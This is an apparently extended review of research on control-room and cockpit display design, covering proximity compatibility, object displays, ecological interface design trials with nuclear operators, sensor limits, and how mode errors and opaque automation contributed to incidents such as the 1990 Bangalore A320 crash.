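Combining variables helps with only some tasks. The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed the best-known rule for deciding when to do it, the proximity compatibility principle. Readings have high proximity in a task if the operator has to combine them, and high proximity on a display if they are near each other, share a colour or belong to the same object. Wickens (1990), in *The Integration of Complex Information from Auditory and Visual Channels Under Stress*, argues that the two kinds of proximity should match. An operator looking for a leak in the tank should have the inflow and outflow in one graphic, but one who only wants to know whether the inflow pump is delivering 10 litres a second is better off with a separate reading.

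The strong form of the principle predicts that combined displays work better when people have to integrate readings, and separate displays work better when people need a single reading. The weak form predicts that combined displays are better for both tasks, but by a smaller margin for single readings. The weak form is harder to refute but less useful, because a designer doesn't need a principle to choose a display that is better for both tasks.

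Support for the principle depends on the kind of proximity the designer uses. In experiments on displays that warn pilots of a stall, moving three indicators closer together neither helped people combine them nor made it harder to read just one. Irrelevant items interfered with both tasks, and interfered more when they were closer. *Spatial Layout of Displayed Information* reports better evidence that distance matters. Separating the values in a table reduced accuracy, but only on complex questions that required combining them, probably because searching the table competed with remembering the values.

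Wickens writes that giving related indicators the same colour helped people combine them, as the principle predicts. But Haarbauer, who appears to be describing the same series of experiments, reports only a trend in one experiment and a marginally significant effect on accuracy in another, with no effect on speed.

Most of the supporting evidence comes from studies of object displays. In 1987 Melody Carswell and Wickens reported that a radial polygon was better than a bar graph for combining variables, but the bar graph was better for detecting an abnormal value. Bennett, Toms and Woods found a similar pattern in 1993 when they compared an object display with a bar graph. According to Haarbauer, the object display's advantage depended on whether people had to combine the data or recall a single value.

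### Objects or emergent features

Wickens first explained these results mainly by how people see objects. Attention tends to take in a whole object at once, so someone looking at a polygon could process all its variables together instead of one by one. On this explanation, any clear object should help with any task that requires combining data.

Carswell and Wickens (1984), in *Stimulus Integrality in Displays of System Input-Output Relationships*, had 24 people monitor two simulated systems in three two-hour sessions. Each system had two inputs that determined its output, and the displays were a triangle and a bar graph. But Haarbauer points out that several experiments of this kind, including the 1987 one, used bars that the experimenters had staggered so that no pattern would stand out. This weakens the comparison, because the triangle or polygon differed from the bars both in being an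 object and in having a useful shape.

In *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection*, Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach (1988) designed a bar graph with a strong emergent feature that corresponded to the relation people had to monitor. It outperformed a triangular object display that had been better than weaker bar graphs in earlier research. In *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance*, Sanderson, Flach and colleagues (1989) found the same advantage for the bar graph in two studies, and could not replicate or generalise the earlier results in favour of object displays. They concluded that object displays are better only under limited conditions, and that designers would do better to look for a good emergent feature.

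Wickens later revised the principle to give emergent features a larger role, so the two sides now agree on much of the practical advice. They still disagree about whether showing variables as a single object helps beyond the effect of its shape. There is some evidence that people check an object display just as quickly when it contains more variables, as one would expect if they take it in all at once. But Haarbauer cites a study that found people could do the same with bar graphs.

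A later experiment also counts against objects. *Emergent Features and Perceptual Objects* (Holt, Bennett and Flach, 2015) compared how quickly and accurately people identified the state of a system with four displays. People did best with a new configural display, followed by a bar graph, then letters and numbers, and finally a polar graphic (another name for the radial polygon). The researchers designed the new display and favour emergent features, so the order of the other three is the fairer test. The polygon was the only closed object among those three, and people did worse with it than with letters and numbers.

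Emergent features don't work automatically either. In an experiment reported in *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory* (1992), a display with a well-chosen emergent feature was no better than two others for detecting failures. The researchers thought people might not have discovered what the feature meant, so in a second experiment they explained it and advised people how to use it. This time, results differed between the displays. A crew that gets a new mass-balance graphic will probably need someone to explain why the line leans.

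### Diagnosis

Experiments on diagnosis, in which people classify a set of readings as one of several known states, have produced conflicting results for polygon displays. These displays seem ideal for the task because each state could have its own recognisable shape.

Bruce Coury and colleagues had people sort sets of four readings into four states. In 1986 they found that people were faster with a radial polygon than with a table of numbers, and a later study found that this advantage grew under time pressure. But when Coury and Purcell added a bar graph in 1988, people did better with it than with either of the others. They then repeated the experiment with more cases that lay far from the typical example of any state. People were slowest with the polygon on these uncertain cases.

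The researchers' explanation was that people can recognise a typical case by its shape but have to check a borderline one value by value, which is easier with bars. Coury (1992) similarly argues that people can process object displays faster when they can link an arrangement of elements to a specific response. Unfamiliar faults in a control room are more like the borderline cases, because the crew has not learned a shape for them.

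Haarbauer objects that the comparison was unfair. The bar graph had labelled grid lines at exactly the values that separated one state from another, and the polygon had nothing equivalent. He also notes that four variables may be too few, since some studies found that polygons work better with more corners.

His own experiment compared an object display, a bar graph and a numerical display on tasks based on a real system for classifying patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The object display was best when all the variables were equally useful for the diagnosis. When some mattered more than others, its advantage shrank but remained. People also preferred it in every task. This suggests that the earlier results depended partly on the details of the displays, though classifying known stages of one illness is easier than recognising a fault nobody has seen before.

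Finding the cause of a failure may favour separate displays more strongly. In *Engineering Psychology*, Gopher and Kimchi (1989) review an experiment by Casey in which people had to detect failures and then diagnose them. Separate displays were better for both tasks, even though the variables were closely related. To find the cause, people had to concentrate on individual parts of the display, and an object display made that harder.

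### Reading single values in a combined display

A shape that makes the relation between variables easy to see can make the individual variables harder to read. In the stall experiments, a well-designed object helped people judge the risk of a stall but made it harder to check individual flight readings. Wickens describes another experiment, in which people judged threats during a simulated flight. A rectangle was best for combining the variables, a bar graph came second, and a coloured bar, which showed one variable by its length and another by its colour, came last. The order was reversed for reading single variables.

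*The effect of emergent features on judgments of quantity* (Peebles, 2008) found that shapes can also bias people's readings. When people compared individual values in radial polygons, bar graphs and line graphs, emergent features distorted their judgements in ways that resembled well-known geometric illusions. In a second experiment, people did worst with polygons when combining several values into one overall comparison, even though polygons should be better suited to that task. Their answers suggested that they either judged the whole shape or went through the values one at a time, depending on what the polygon looked like. Peebles used a wide range of values, so his polygons may have been more irregular than those in earlier studies.

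Researchers have tested a few ways to reduce this drawback. When each part of the stall display had its own colour, people read single values better and their combined judgement did not get worse. This change is easy to make, but a control room that already uses red and yellow for alarms has fewer colours available.

A display can also show the values and the relation between them together. Nothelfer and Franconeri describe a study by Srinivasan and colleagues that added marks for the differences to ordinary paired bars. People found the largest change faster and more accurately with the marks than with the bars alone. They also read the change in a particular category faster, but no more accurately. This design keeps the original values on the screen, whereas a display of differences alone does not.

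Designers can also draw faint reference polygons behind a radial polygon, which work like grid lines behind bars. Haarbauer's criticism of the diagnosis studies suggests that such lines matter, but those studies did not test them separately. The tank display could similarly have a scale along each bar, with the current flow printed at the bar's end. The operator could then see the wedge and still read that the inflow is 10.

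The balance between the two kinds of reading may shift under pressure. In the threat experiment, a moderate increase in workload increased the rectangle's advantage. A heavier load reduced the advantage again, but it remained reliable. Loud noise improved performance with both kinds of object and worsened it with the separate bars. Wickens did not claim that these mild laboratory stresses reproduced an emergency, but the results give some reason to show the most important relations as shapes.

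### When less effort does harm

Operators who have to subtract the flows by hand read each one and may notice that one looks odd. They may miss this if they only glance at a line whose slope shows the difference. If the inflow and outflow double from 10 and 8 to 20 and 16, the line gets steeper and the operator can see the change. But if they rise to 20 and 18, the difference is still 2 and the slope stays the same. The bars get longer, but the operator has learned to watch the line, which doesn't change even if a pump is now running dangerously fast.

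A display that is easy to read may discourage people from checking the data behind it, though most of the evidence for this is indirect. Peebles's distortions show that a shape can mislead people even when the individual values are in front of them. The Tower of Hanoi experiments suggest that people learn less about what a display handles for them. Similarly, people may follow software advice without looking at the data behind it.

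Comparisons of these displays usually measure speed and accuracy, which don't show whether an operator would have questioned a faulty sensor. To test this directly, researchers could give one group of operators a mass-balance graphic and another group the numbers, make the inflow meter drift slowly, and record who checks the separate readings and when. The comparison group matters because operators who have to combine readings themselves may not do it, as at Three Mile Island.

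## Ecological interface design and its trials with operators

Ecological interface design is a method for choosing which relations in a monitored process to display. The designer works out the physical and functional constraints of the process and makes them visible on the screen. The mass-balance graphic for a tank works only because its designer knew which relation to draw. A plant has hundreds of such relations, and a designer who draws the ones that mattered in past accidents may leave out one that matters in the next accident. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) explains the reasoning behind the method, which researchers have since tried with students and licensed nuclear operators.

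### Events that nobody planned for

Vicente and Rasmussen divide events into three kinds. Operators meet familiar events often and handle them from experience. They have little experience of unfamiliar events, but the plant's designers have anticipated some of them and prepared a procedure, decision aid or automatic controller. Operators have to improvise when the designers did not anticipate an unfamiliar event.

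Vicente and Rasmussen regard this last kind as the greatest threat to safety. In the 1960s, Rasmussen's group at Risø, a Danish national laboratory, reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents. They traced the errors behind them to situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. Like any accident review, theirs omits the surprises that operators handled well, but it is a reasonable guide to where a plant's defences fail.

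After Three Mile Island, designers usually decided what a control room should show by listing accident scenarios and working out which readings would identify each one. This approach can't help with a scenario that isn't on the list. Vicente and Rasmussen instead start from what must be true whenever the plant is working properly.

In a constructed example, water enters a tank at 20°C and 2 litres a second, passes a heater that draws 168 kilowatts, and leaves at the same rate. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the water should leave at 20 + 168 / (2 × 4.2) = 40°C. If it settles at 35°C, the measurements account for only 126 of the 168 kilowatts. Part of the heater may have burnt out, heat may be escaping through damaged insulation, or a flow meter may be reading too low. The gap appears even if the designer didn't anticipate any of these causes.

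On this view, a fault breaks one or more of the constraints that hold during normal operation, and an operator detects the fault by noticing the broken constraint. This requires seeing every variable in the constraint. In the example, these are the flow, both temperatures and the heater's power. If any one is missing, the other three could be consistent with a tank that is working normally. Nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, so Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the display should include all the constraints that matter to the plant's goals.

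### One plant, five descriptions

To find those constraints, the designer describes the plant at several levels. Rasmussen called the set of descriptions an abstraction hierarchy. All the levels are about the same plant, but each uses its own concepts. The number of levels varies between fields, and Vicente and Rasmussen use five for process plants. For the heated tank, they might look like this:

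| Level | What it describes | The heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | what the plant is for | deliver 2 litres a second at 40°C |
| Abstract function | flows of mass, energy, information or value | 168 kilowatts in, 168 kilowatts carried away by the water |
| Generalised function | the basic functions | heating, storing and moving water |
| Physical function | the components, their settings and connections | heater at full power, inlet valve half open |
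| Physical form | what the components look like and where they are | heater at the bottom of the tank, beside the drain |

An operator can move up a level to see why something is there, or down a level to see how the plant achieves it. An operator who sees that the water is too cold can go down to the energy flows, find that 42 kilowatts are missing, and then look only at the parts that produce, carry or hold heat. A hierarchy of buildings, rooms and cabinets also narrows a search, but the right room may be full of equipment unrelated to heating.

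Vicente and Rasmussen cite evidence that people already think this way. Researchers recorded chess players, programmers, repair technicians and nuclear operators talking through problems, and could place what they said on the levels of such a hierarchy. The speakers usually began at a high level and worked down. This evidence is encouraging but not very strong, because a flexible scheme of five levels can probably fit many ways of solving a problem. Studies also often find that experts organise their knowledge by function, but Vicente and Rasmussen say it would go well beyond the data to conclude that experts have an abstraction hierarchy in their heads.

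### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what the display shows. To decide how to show it, Vicente and Rasmussen use Rasmussen's distinction between three ways people control their actions.

In skill-based behaviour, a person responds to continuous signals with practised movements and little thought, as when steering a car along a lane. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar sign and takes the action associated with it. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning about how the system works. It is slow and prone to error, but people need it when they have no suitable skill or rule. An operator may treat the same temperature reading of 35°C as a sign to turn up the heater or, if the heater is already at full power, as a fact to reason from.

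Rules fail when conditions change without the operator realising it, a problem Vicente and Rasmussen call a procedural trap. At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level was normally a good sign of how much water the reactor held. During the accident it no longer was, and nothing about the reading showed the crew that this had changed.

Vicente and Rasmussen want displays to let people use perception where possible, partly because of an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but their answers were spread more than ten times as widely as those of the people who judged by eye. Operators would often be better off with small errors than with an occasional enormous one. But Vicente and Rasmussen warn against generalising too far, and do not claim that perception always beats analysis.

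People also tend to rely on what a display shows even when they know more. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of possible causes of a failure and asked them to estimate how likely different causes were. People largely ignored causes left out of the diagram. Telling them to consider the missing causes weakened this tendency but didn't eliminate it, and technical experts showed it too. In a similar study of management decisions, people given a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than those given none.

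These findings support the demand for completeness, but they also point to a risk in ecological design. If the designer misses a constraint, the crew may trust the display as a full model of the plant and overlook what it omits. A crew reading separate dials is less likely to mistake them for a complete explanation of the plant.

### Three design principles

Vicente and Rasmussen derive one principle from each kind of behaviour:

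1. For skills, operators should act directly on the objects in the display, for example by dragging a valve's pointer rather than typing a command. Small visual elements should combine into larger ones in the same way that small movements combine into longer sequences.
2. For rules, each constraint of the process should correspond consistently to one visible cue.
3. For knowledge, the display should present the plant as an abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can reason with a model on the screen instead of one they have to hold in their heads.

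The second principle is the most ambitious. If a cue follows the physics, an operator who merely responds to it will act much like someone who has reasoned the problem through. In the heated tank, the designer could draw the heater's power and the heat carried away by the water as two bars that should be the same length, so that any difference means some heat is unaccounted for. The operator would not need to remember when that rule applies, because the energy balance always applies. A plot with the boiling line drawn in would have given the crew at Three Mile Island a similar cue.

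The principles of ecological interface design cover what a display should show and in what form. Vicente and Rasmussen leave other problems, such as visual momentum between screens, to other methods.

### DURESS

Most of the early tests used DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a computer model of a small plant in which the operator supplies two reservoirs with water and keeps each at its required temperature. The researchers built two interfaces for it. The physical interface (P) showed the component settings and the variables that the operator had to keep on target. The physical and functional interface (P+F) also showed the higher levels of the hierarchy, such as the mass and energy balances.

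In the first experiment, which Vicente and Rasmussen summarise in their 1992 paper, people watched the plant without controlling it. Some knew the relevant theory well and others did not. Each run lasted 25 to 30 seconds. In some runs the plant worked normally, in others it had a single fault, and in the rest the variables changed in ways that broke the laws of physics. Afterwards the participants recalled the final values and said what state the plant was in. To keep the situations unfamiliar, the experimenters gave no feedback, no training in diagnosis and no hint about which faults to expect.

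People diagnosed the plant better with P+F, but mainly if they knew the theory. Those who remembered the functional variables well also tended to diagnose well, while memory for the physical variables was not significantly related to diagnosis. P+F users remembered the functional variables better than P users did, as expected, since P did not display them. People remembered the values less well in runs with impossible physics, although the screen looked the same, so they must have been using the relations between the values and not just the graphics.

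Because watching for half a minute is very different from running a plant, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had people control an interactive version, DURESS II, over six months. They compared an ecological interface with one based on a piping and instrumentation diagram, an engineering drawing of how pipes, valves and instruments connect. The participants started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with both routine and unusual faults. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that participants using the ecological interface detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster.

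The advantage therefore lasted through months of practice, which answers one of the main doubts about experiments with beginners. But the participants differed substantially from one another, and not everyone who used the good interface became a good operator. Large individual differences make it harder to tell how much of a gap between groups is due to the display.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

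Dinadis and Vicente (1996) applied the method to power plants in *Ecological interface design for a power plant feedwater subsystem*, but tests with professional crews came much later. A decade after that paper, Lau and Jamieson (2006) still described evidence of benefits in industrial settings as "in short supply" in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*.

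They and their colleagues then ran one of the most realistic trials of the method. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, recruited six licensed crews from a boiling-water reactor and tested them at Halden, Norway, on a full simulator of a plant identical to their own. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the crew member who looked after it. The researchers compared three sets of displays:

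- The traditional displays were computerised versions of the plant's original wall panels.
- The advanced displays kept the same diagrams and added some configural graphics and small trend graphs.
- The ecological displays followed the method of Vicente and Rasmussen.

Each crew trained for seven hours and then ran six scenarios, three with disturbances that plant procedures covered and three with disturbances they did not. Each crew used each set of displays once with each type of scenario. In each scenario, the crew monitored for five to ten minutes before the first alarm and then dealt with the problem for 30 to 40 minutes. An expert watched and scored the operators' actions against a solution written beforehand.

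The ecological displays had a marked advantage when operators were monitoring before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. Differences were negligible in other situations, and the type of display made no significant difference overall (p = .41). The combined effect of display, scenario type and phase was significant (p = .02) and accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores.

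An advantage before the first alarm matters because a crew that notices a problem early may be able to stop it from becoming serious. The theory predicted this advantage, but it also predicted one after the alarm, when the crew still had to solve a problem without a procedure. Lau and colleagues suggest that by then the operators were largely carrying out plans they had already made, and that the controls worked the same way with all three sets of displays. The alarm displays were also the same, so the first alarm may have drawn every crew's attention to the same place.

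The finding is also less secure than the realism of the setting suggests. With six crews, the decisive comparison rests on only six scores for each set of displays. To isolate problem solving, the researchers also adjusted the scores statistically for the operators' own ratings of workload. But the advanced and ecological displays had lowered workload compared with the traditional ones. If a display helps partly by reducing workload, the adjusted scores leave out part of its effect.

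Catherine Burns and colleagues found much the same pattern for situation awareness in a full simulator with licensed operators. The ecological displays did better than traditional ones only in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, where crews could not rely on procedures. Burns worked with the same research group, so this confirmation is not really independent.

The pattern fits Vicente and Rasmussen's earlier view that a method that starts from the operator's tasks suits highly procedural work better than their own. A crew following a procedure needs the next step and the readings that go with it, and a picture of the plant's energy balance may add little.

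### Water level at the Leningrad plant

A Russian trial produced much larger effects. Anokhin and Ivkin's *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity* describes a display they designed to help operators at the Leningrad nuclear plant control the water level in the drum-separators by hand when the automatic controller fails. Drum-separators are large horizontal vessels in which steam separates from water. If the water level goes beyond certain limits, the plant automatically cuts power or shuts down the reactor. Controlling it by hand is difficult because operators have to balance several flows while the level responds late and sometimes counterintuitively.

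The display shows each vessel as a circle partly filled with blue water. The left half of the water's surface traces the last three minutes, and the right half shows a forecast for the next three. A line between two bars shows whether the flows balance, much like the line in the mass-balance graphic.

Six licensed operators each did four short exercises and three realistic scenarios in the plant's simulator, once with the conventional panels and once with the new display. They finished faster with the new display in about 80 percent of the 42 comparisons, often in half the time or less. They also made their first response sooner in 92 percent of the comparisons and made errors a quarter as often.

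Those figures probably overstate the display's benefits. The operators did each exercise on the conventional panels first, then repeated it with the new display, so they had already practised it. The three-minute forecast would also help on a conventional panel, and a designer could add it there without following any ecological principle. The gains were clearest in the simple exercises and less evident in the realistic scenarios. Anokhin and Ivkin concluded that the display needed extra logic and a pointer to guide the operator's actions, because operators sometimes reacted late or too sharply.

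The researchers also tested whether operators could understand the display without an explanation, which few experiments check. The operators worked out 76 percent of its elements from a still picture. Most had trouble with the history and forecast because they thought the horizontal axis showed flow rather than time. Another graph confused most of them, and the researchers removed it.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

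The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people and animals perceive an environment in terms of what they can do in it. In one of his examples, a driver sees a field of safe travel, the stretch of road the car can move into without hitting anything, and steers to stay inside it. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes how designers have tried to draw such fields for pilots and air traffic controllers.

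A pilot's work differs from a plant operator's. When equipment fails in flight, pilots usually don't search for the exact cause. They reconfigure the aircraft, manage what they have left and find somewhere to land, and mechanics diagnose the fault later. The constraints worth displaying are therefore mostly limits on where the aircraft can go.

What an ecological display shows depends partly on how far ahead the pilot is looking. A display for avoiding mountains shows how steeply the aircraft can climb, drawn against the terrain ahead, and accounts for the few seconds it takes to pull up. A display for planning the rest of a flight shows where the pilot can move a point on the route and still arrive on time. Those few seconds don't matter on that time scale. Van Paassen and colleagues report that most designs had covered a single time span and that nobody had yet built one display for several.

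This makes it risky to apply results from one field to the other. The best evidence from nuclear simulators concerns how operators notice unexpected faults, while many of the aviation displays help pilots choose a path. A pilot could benefit from seeing the available paths even when nothing has gone wrong, and a trial limited to faults would not measure that benefit.

### Was the comparison fair?

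In the DURESS experiments, the P interface lacked information that the P+F interface provided, so the result might show only that people diagnose faults better with more relevant data. If so, a column of extra numbers would have worked just as well.

Christoffersen and colleagues expected readers to object that the conventional interface was an unfairly weak comparison, and replied that interfaces like it were not unusual in actual control rooms. That reply is useful to a plant manager deciding whether to replace an existing display, but not to a designer who wants to know whether the benefit came from the added content or from the graphics. Vicente and Rasmussen would say that choosing the content is half of the method, so a benefit from content is still evidence for it.

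The comparison in the Halden trial was fairer because the advanced displays already had some configural graphics and trends. Operators still did better at monitoring for unexpected events when they used the ecological displays.

A later experiment with a simulated factory tried to separate the effects of two features of ecological design, the graphics and the ability to act directly on the display. Six graduate students, acting as supervisors, scheduled parts through machining centres using four interfaces. Two had ecological graphics and two had mostly letters and numbers. In each pair, one let the student drag parts with a mouse and the other required keyboard commands. Each student used every interface over eight sessions of about an hour and a half.

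The mouse mainly affected how quickly and efficiently students gave commands, and the main effect of the graphics was on how well the factory met its production goals. In all 36 significant differences in production results between an interface with the graphics and one without, the interface with the graphics did better. But several of the production measures summarized the same gap between planned and actual production, so these differences provide far less evidence than 36 independent results would. The interface with both the graphics and the mouse was the best overall. The simulation paused while students entered a command, so the mouse can't have improved production simply by saving time.

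Even this experiment did not isolate the effect of the graphics. The interfaces without graphics also left out the higher-level information and made students switch between displays to see data that the other interfaces showed together. The students' poorer results with these interfaces could come from the missing information, the effort of finding data, or the lack of graphics. An experiment to settle the matter would show one group the energy balance of the heated tank as two bars, give a second group the imbalance as a number ("42 kilowatts missing"), and give a third only the separate readings.

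In an earlier version of the factory experiment, most measures showed no significant difference. The researchers then made the work less predictable and increased the time pressure, and the benefit was larger, as one would expect from the theory. But the same six students took part both times, so the result would be more convincing if it were repeated with a new group.

### When sensors are missing or wrong

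A display of higher-level information depends more on its sensors than a row of dials does. If the flow meter on the heated tank reads 25 percent too low, the screen will show 42 kilowatts missing from a tank that has lost no heat. Vicente and Rasmussen listed sensors among the limits of their method from the start. Readings are noisy, models of a plant are inexact, and some of the variables a designer would like to show can't be measured directly.

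Sensor noise alone can make the second principle hard to follow. If small sensor errors make the heated tank's energy balance uncertain by 10 kilowatts, the two bars will almost never match exactly, and operators will learn to ignore small gaps. They would probably notice 42 missing kilowatts but not 8. A shaded band showing the normal range would help, but the designer would have to decide how wide to make it.

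In his thesis, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) used a simulated pasteurisation plant to test how sensor failures affect operators' performance. He compared an ecological interface with a conventional mimic display, which shows measured values on a diagram of the plant. Sensor failures did not make steady control worse with either display.

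The location of the sensors mattered more. The higher-level information seemed to support diagnosis when it came from dedicated sensors, but diagnosis suffered when the software had to derive it from sensors farther away in the process. For example, if the only thermometer for the heated tank is at the far end of a long outlet pipe, heat lost from the pipe will look like heat lost from the tank. With distant sensors, the ecological interface still helped operators somewhat in detecting and reasoning about faults, compared with the mimic display, but their diagnoses were less accurate. Reising found neither interface superior on average for diagnosis or control.

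This objection is the most serious because it applies to existing plants, whose owners installed sensors for other purposes. Reising also gave the best reply, extending the abstraction hierarchy so that designers can use it to work out which instruments a display will need. In a new plant, they can specify the sensors before anyone lays the pipes. In an old one, they may have to pay for new sensors or leave some constraints off the display, and they should at least mark which values are measured and which are calculated. Reising also thought that a formal analysis of what operators do might improve the interface and fill a gap in the original method.

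### Few participants, many of them students

The trials with professional operators had six crews at Halden and six individuals at Leningrad. In samples this small, one unusually good or tired crew or operator can shift an average noticeably. Both trials compared each crew's or operator's performance across different displays, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Students are easier to recruit than operators, but a common worry is that they behave differently. Vicente gave participants long experience with DURESS so that they would more closely resemble experienced operators. Six months of practice is certainly better than an afternoon, but it could not have taught them what it is like to be responsible for a plant or to have followed its procedures for years. Greg Jamieson instead tested an ecological interface with professional operators from the petrochemical industry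 in a full simulator. Lau and colleagues report that his results supported many of the laboratory findings.

In a larger trial, reported in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, Vargas (2015) had 48 experienced control room operators try one of three designs for an overview display in sessions of about two hours. Operators performed best overall with one design, while another caused the highest workload but helped their awareness of the plant. Vargas discussed the designs in terms of skills, rules and knowledge but did not compare ecological displays with conventional ones, so the study mainly shows that trials of this size are possible when the task is short. Two hours is also too short to show how people use a display once they know it well.

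### Cost and adoption

A designer who follows the method has to analyse the whole process before drawing anything, and can't analyse constraints that nobody understands. This must take more work than copying the existing panels onto a screen. It is hard to judge how much more, partly because published accounts tend to present only the finished display. Reising recorded the repeated redesigns that led to his display, and remarked that the literature often ignores this part of the design process.

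A company need not pay for ecological displays across a whole plant at once. The Leningrad display covered a single task, and the Halden displays covered one side of the plant, with traditional displays for the rest. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had studied how well such a mixture works, but say it resembles industrial practice. Anokhin (2017), reviewing the Halden research, reports that Burns and colleagues thought ecological displays could be very effective alongside traditional and task-based ones. Because ecological displays showed no advantage where procedures were available, a mixture may be better than a complete replacement.

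Industry was nevertheless slow to adopt the method. *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) attributes this to the shortage of tests in realistic settings. That is plausible, but another obstacle may be that these displays help mainly with rare, unforeseen events. On most shifts, a new display will seem no better than the old one, and its owner may wait many years to recover its cost.

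In aviation, standardised instruments and certified training are another obstacle to new displays. Van Paassen and colleagues say that new displays must at first supplement the existing ones and must match their format. A pilot then has one more display to look at and has to learn when to trust it over the standard instruments.

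## Displays that show what the automation is doing

Even a clear display of a process may not let an operator predict what will happen next, because that also depends on the automation controlling the process. Suppose the level in a tank is falling. If the controller is emptying the tank on schedule, the fall is normal, but if the controller is meant to hold the level steady, something has gone wrong. An operator who sees only the tank can't tell which. Earl Wiener found that pilots of automated airliners kept asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing that and what it would do next. Operators also need to know how close the automation is to the limit of what it can do.

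### A drug infusion that seemed to be off

During heart surgery, anaesthetists use powerful drugs to control the patient's blood pressure and heart rate. Richard Cook, David Woods and their colleagues investigated a series of incidents with a device that regulates how fast these drugs flow from a drip. The physician enters a target in drops per minute. The device counts the drops as they form in a small chamber and adjusts the flow to match the target. It has three buttons, each with several functions, and a small screen that shows the target rate and messages.

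In each incident, faulty assembly or a problem in the device caused the patient to receive the drug while the device was supposed to be off or halted. Under some conditions, the drug flowed very fast with little or no external sign. The physicians saw the patient's condition change, but they believed the device was delivering nothing, so they did not suspect it and treated the changes with other therapies. Luckily this worked, and no patient was harmed.

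These physicians could see what was happening to the patient but not what the automated device was doing. Like the relief valve light at Three Mile Island, the target rate on the screen showed only what someone had commanded. The device was already counting drops, so the screen could have displayed the count, although a badly assembled device might also miscount.

The alarms did not help much. The same fault could produce several different messages, depending on operating modes that the screen didn't show. When an alarm recurred, it was very hard for the physician to tell whether any drug had flowed since the last one. In a clear case of clumsy automation, most alarms came when the physicians were busiest, as the patient was being taken off the bypass machine and they might have up to six of these devices set up.

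### Mode errors

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a device but is wrong in its current mode. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, describe an airliner whose pilots use one display window to set a descent either as a vertical speed or as an angle, and 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same there as 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 2.5-degree descent takes the aircraft down by about 660 feet a minute, so a pilot who enters that angle while the window is set to vertical speed descends nearly four times as fast as intended. A presentation by SA Technologies lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, as a possible case of mode error.

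Researchers first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. An airliner's automation can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or approaches an unsafe speed, so a pilot can get into trouble by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods use the term mode awareness for the ability to keep track of what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do.

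When pilots lose track of what the automation is doing, they often experience an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something they didn't expect or doesn't do something they expected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just been given a command, the crew don't fully understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing.

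### The descent at Bangalore

In February 1990 an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods explain the part the automation played, which went roughly as follows:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude that the crew had set as a target. The automation switched to a mode for levelling off, called altitude acquisition.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Usually a pilot must also pull a knob to start the descent in the mode called open descent. During altitude acquisition, selecting the lower altitude is enough.
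3. The mode indication changed. The pilot had no reason to expect a change, and so may not have been watching for one.
4. In open descent the engines go to idle, and the automation holds the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose. It also ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. The pilot presumably still thought that the engines were controlling the speed.
5. Without engine power, the aircraft could keep up its speed only by descending too fast.
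6. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact. The engines were still at idle, and it was too late to recover.

The third and fourth steps are partly inference, because nobody can be sure what the pilot believed or where he was looking. But the account shows how an accurate mode indication can fail to inform a crew. The display showed the correct label, yet a pilot who read it still had to remember that this mode meant idle engines and no altitude limits.

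### What pilots could predict

Sarter and Woods tested how well twenty airline pilots understood such automation by having them fly a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the type with passengers, and six were finishing their training on it. Few had any trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route.

Before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the twenty described pulling back the throttles, reversing the engines and braking. They didn't mention switching off the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. Below 64 knots, it would have pushed the throttles forward again. The other four mentioned it, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know the reason.

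Later the experimenters cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator vanished from a display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though this was the final part of the flight. People are bad at noticing that something is missing, so a missing symbol is a poor way to indicate a fault.

These figures probably understate how well pilots do in everyday flying, because the researchers chose situations that had caused trouble before. Pilots also answered the take-off question by describing what they would do, and a pilot who actually felt the throttles move might well have held them back. The results also do not show how much of the trouble came from the displays. Sarter and Woods blame both poor displays and gaps in the pilots' knowledge, but poor displays could contribute to those gaps, because a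 pilot who never sees what the automation did during a surprise will have a hard time learning from it.

### Mode labels and predicted paths

Woods and Sarter report that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from what the aircraft does, rather than from the mode indications. For example, the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, or passes the point where it should have started down. By then there may not be much time left.

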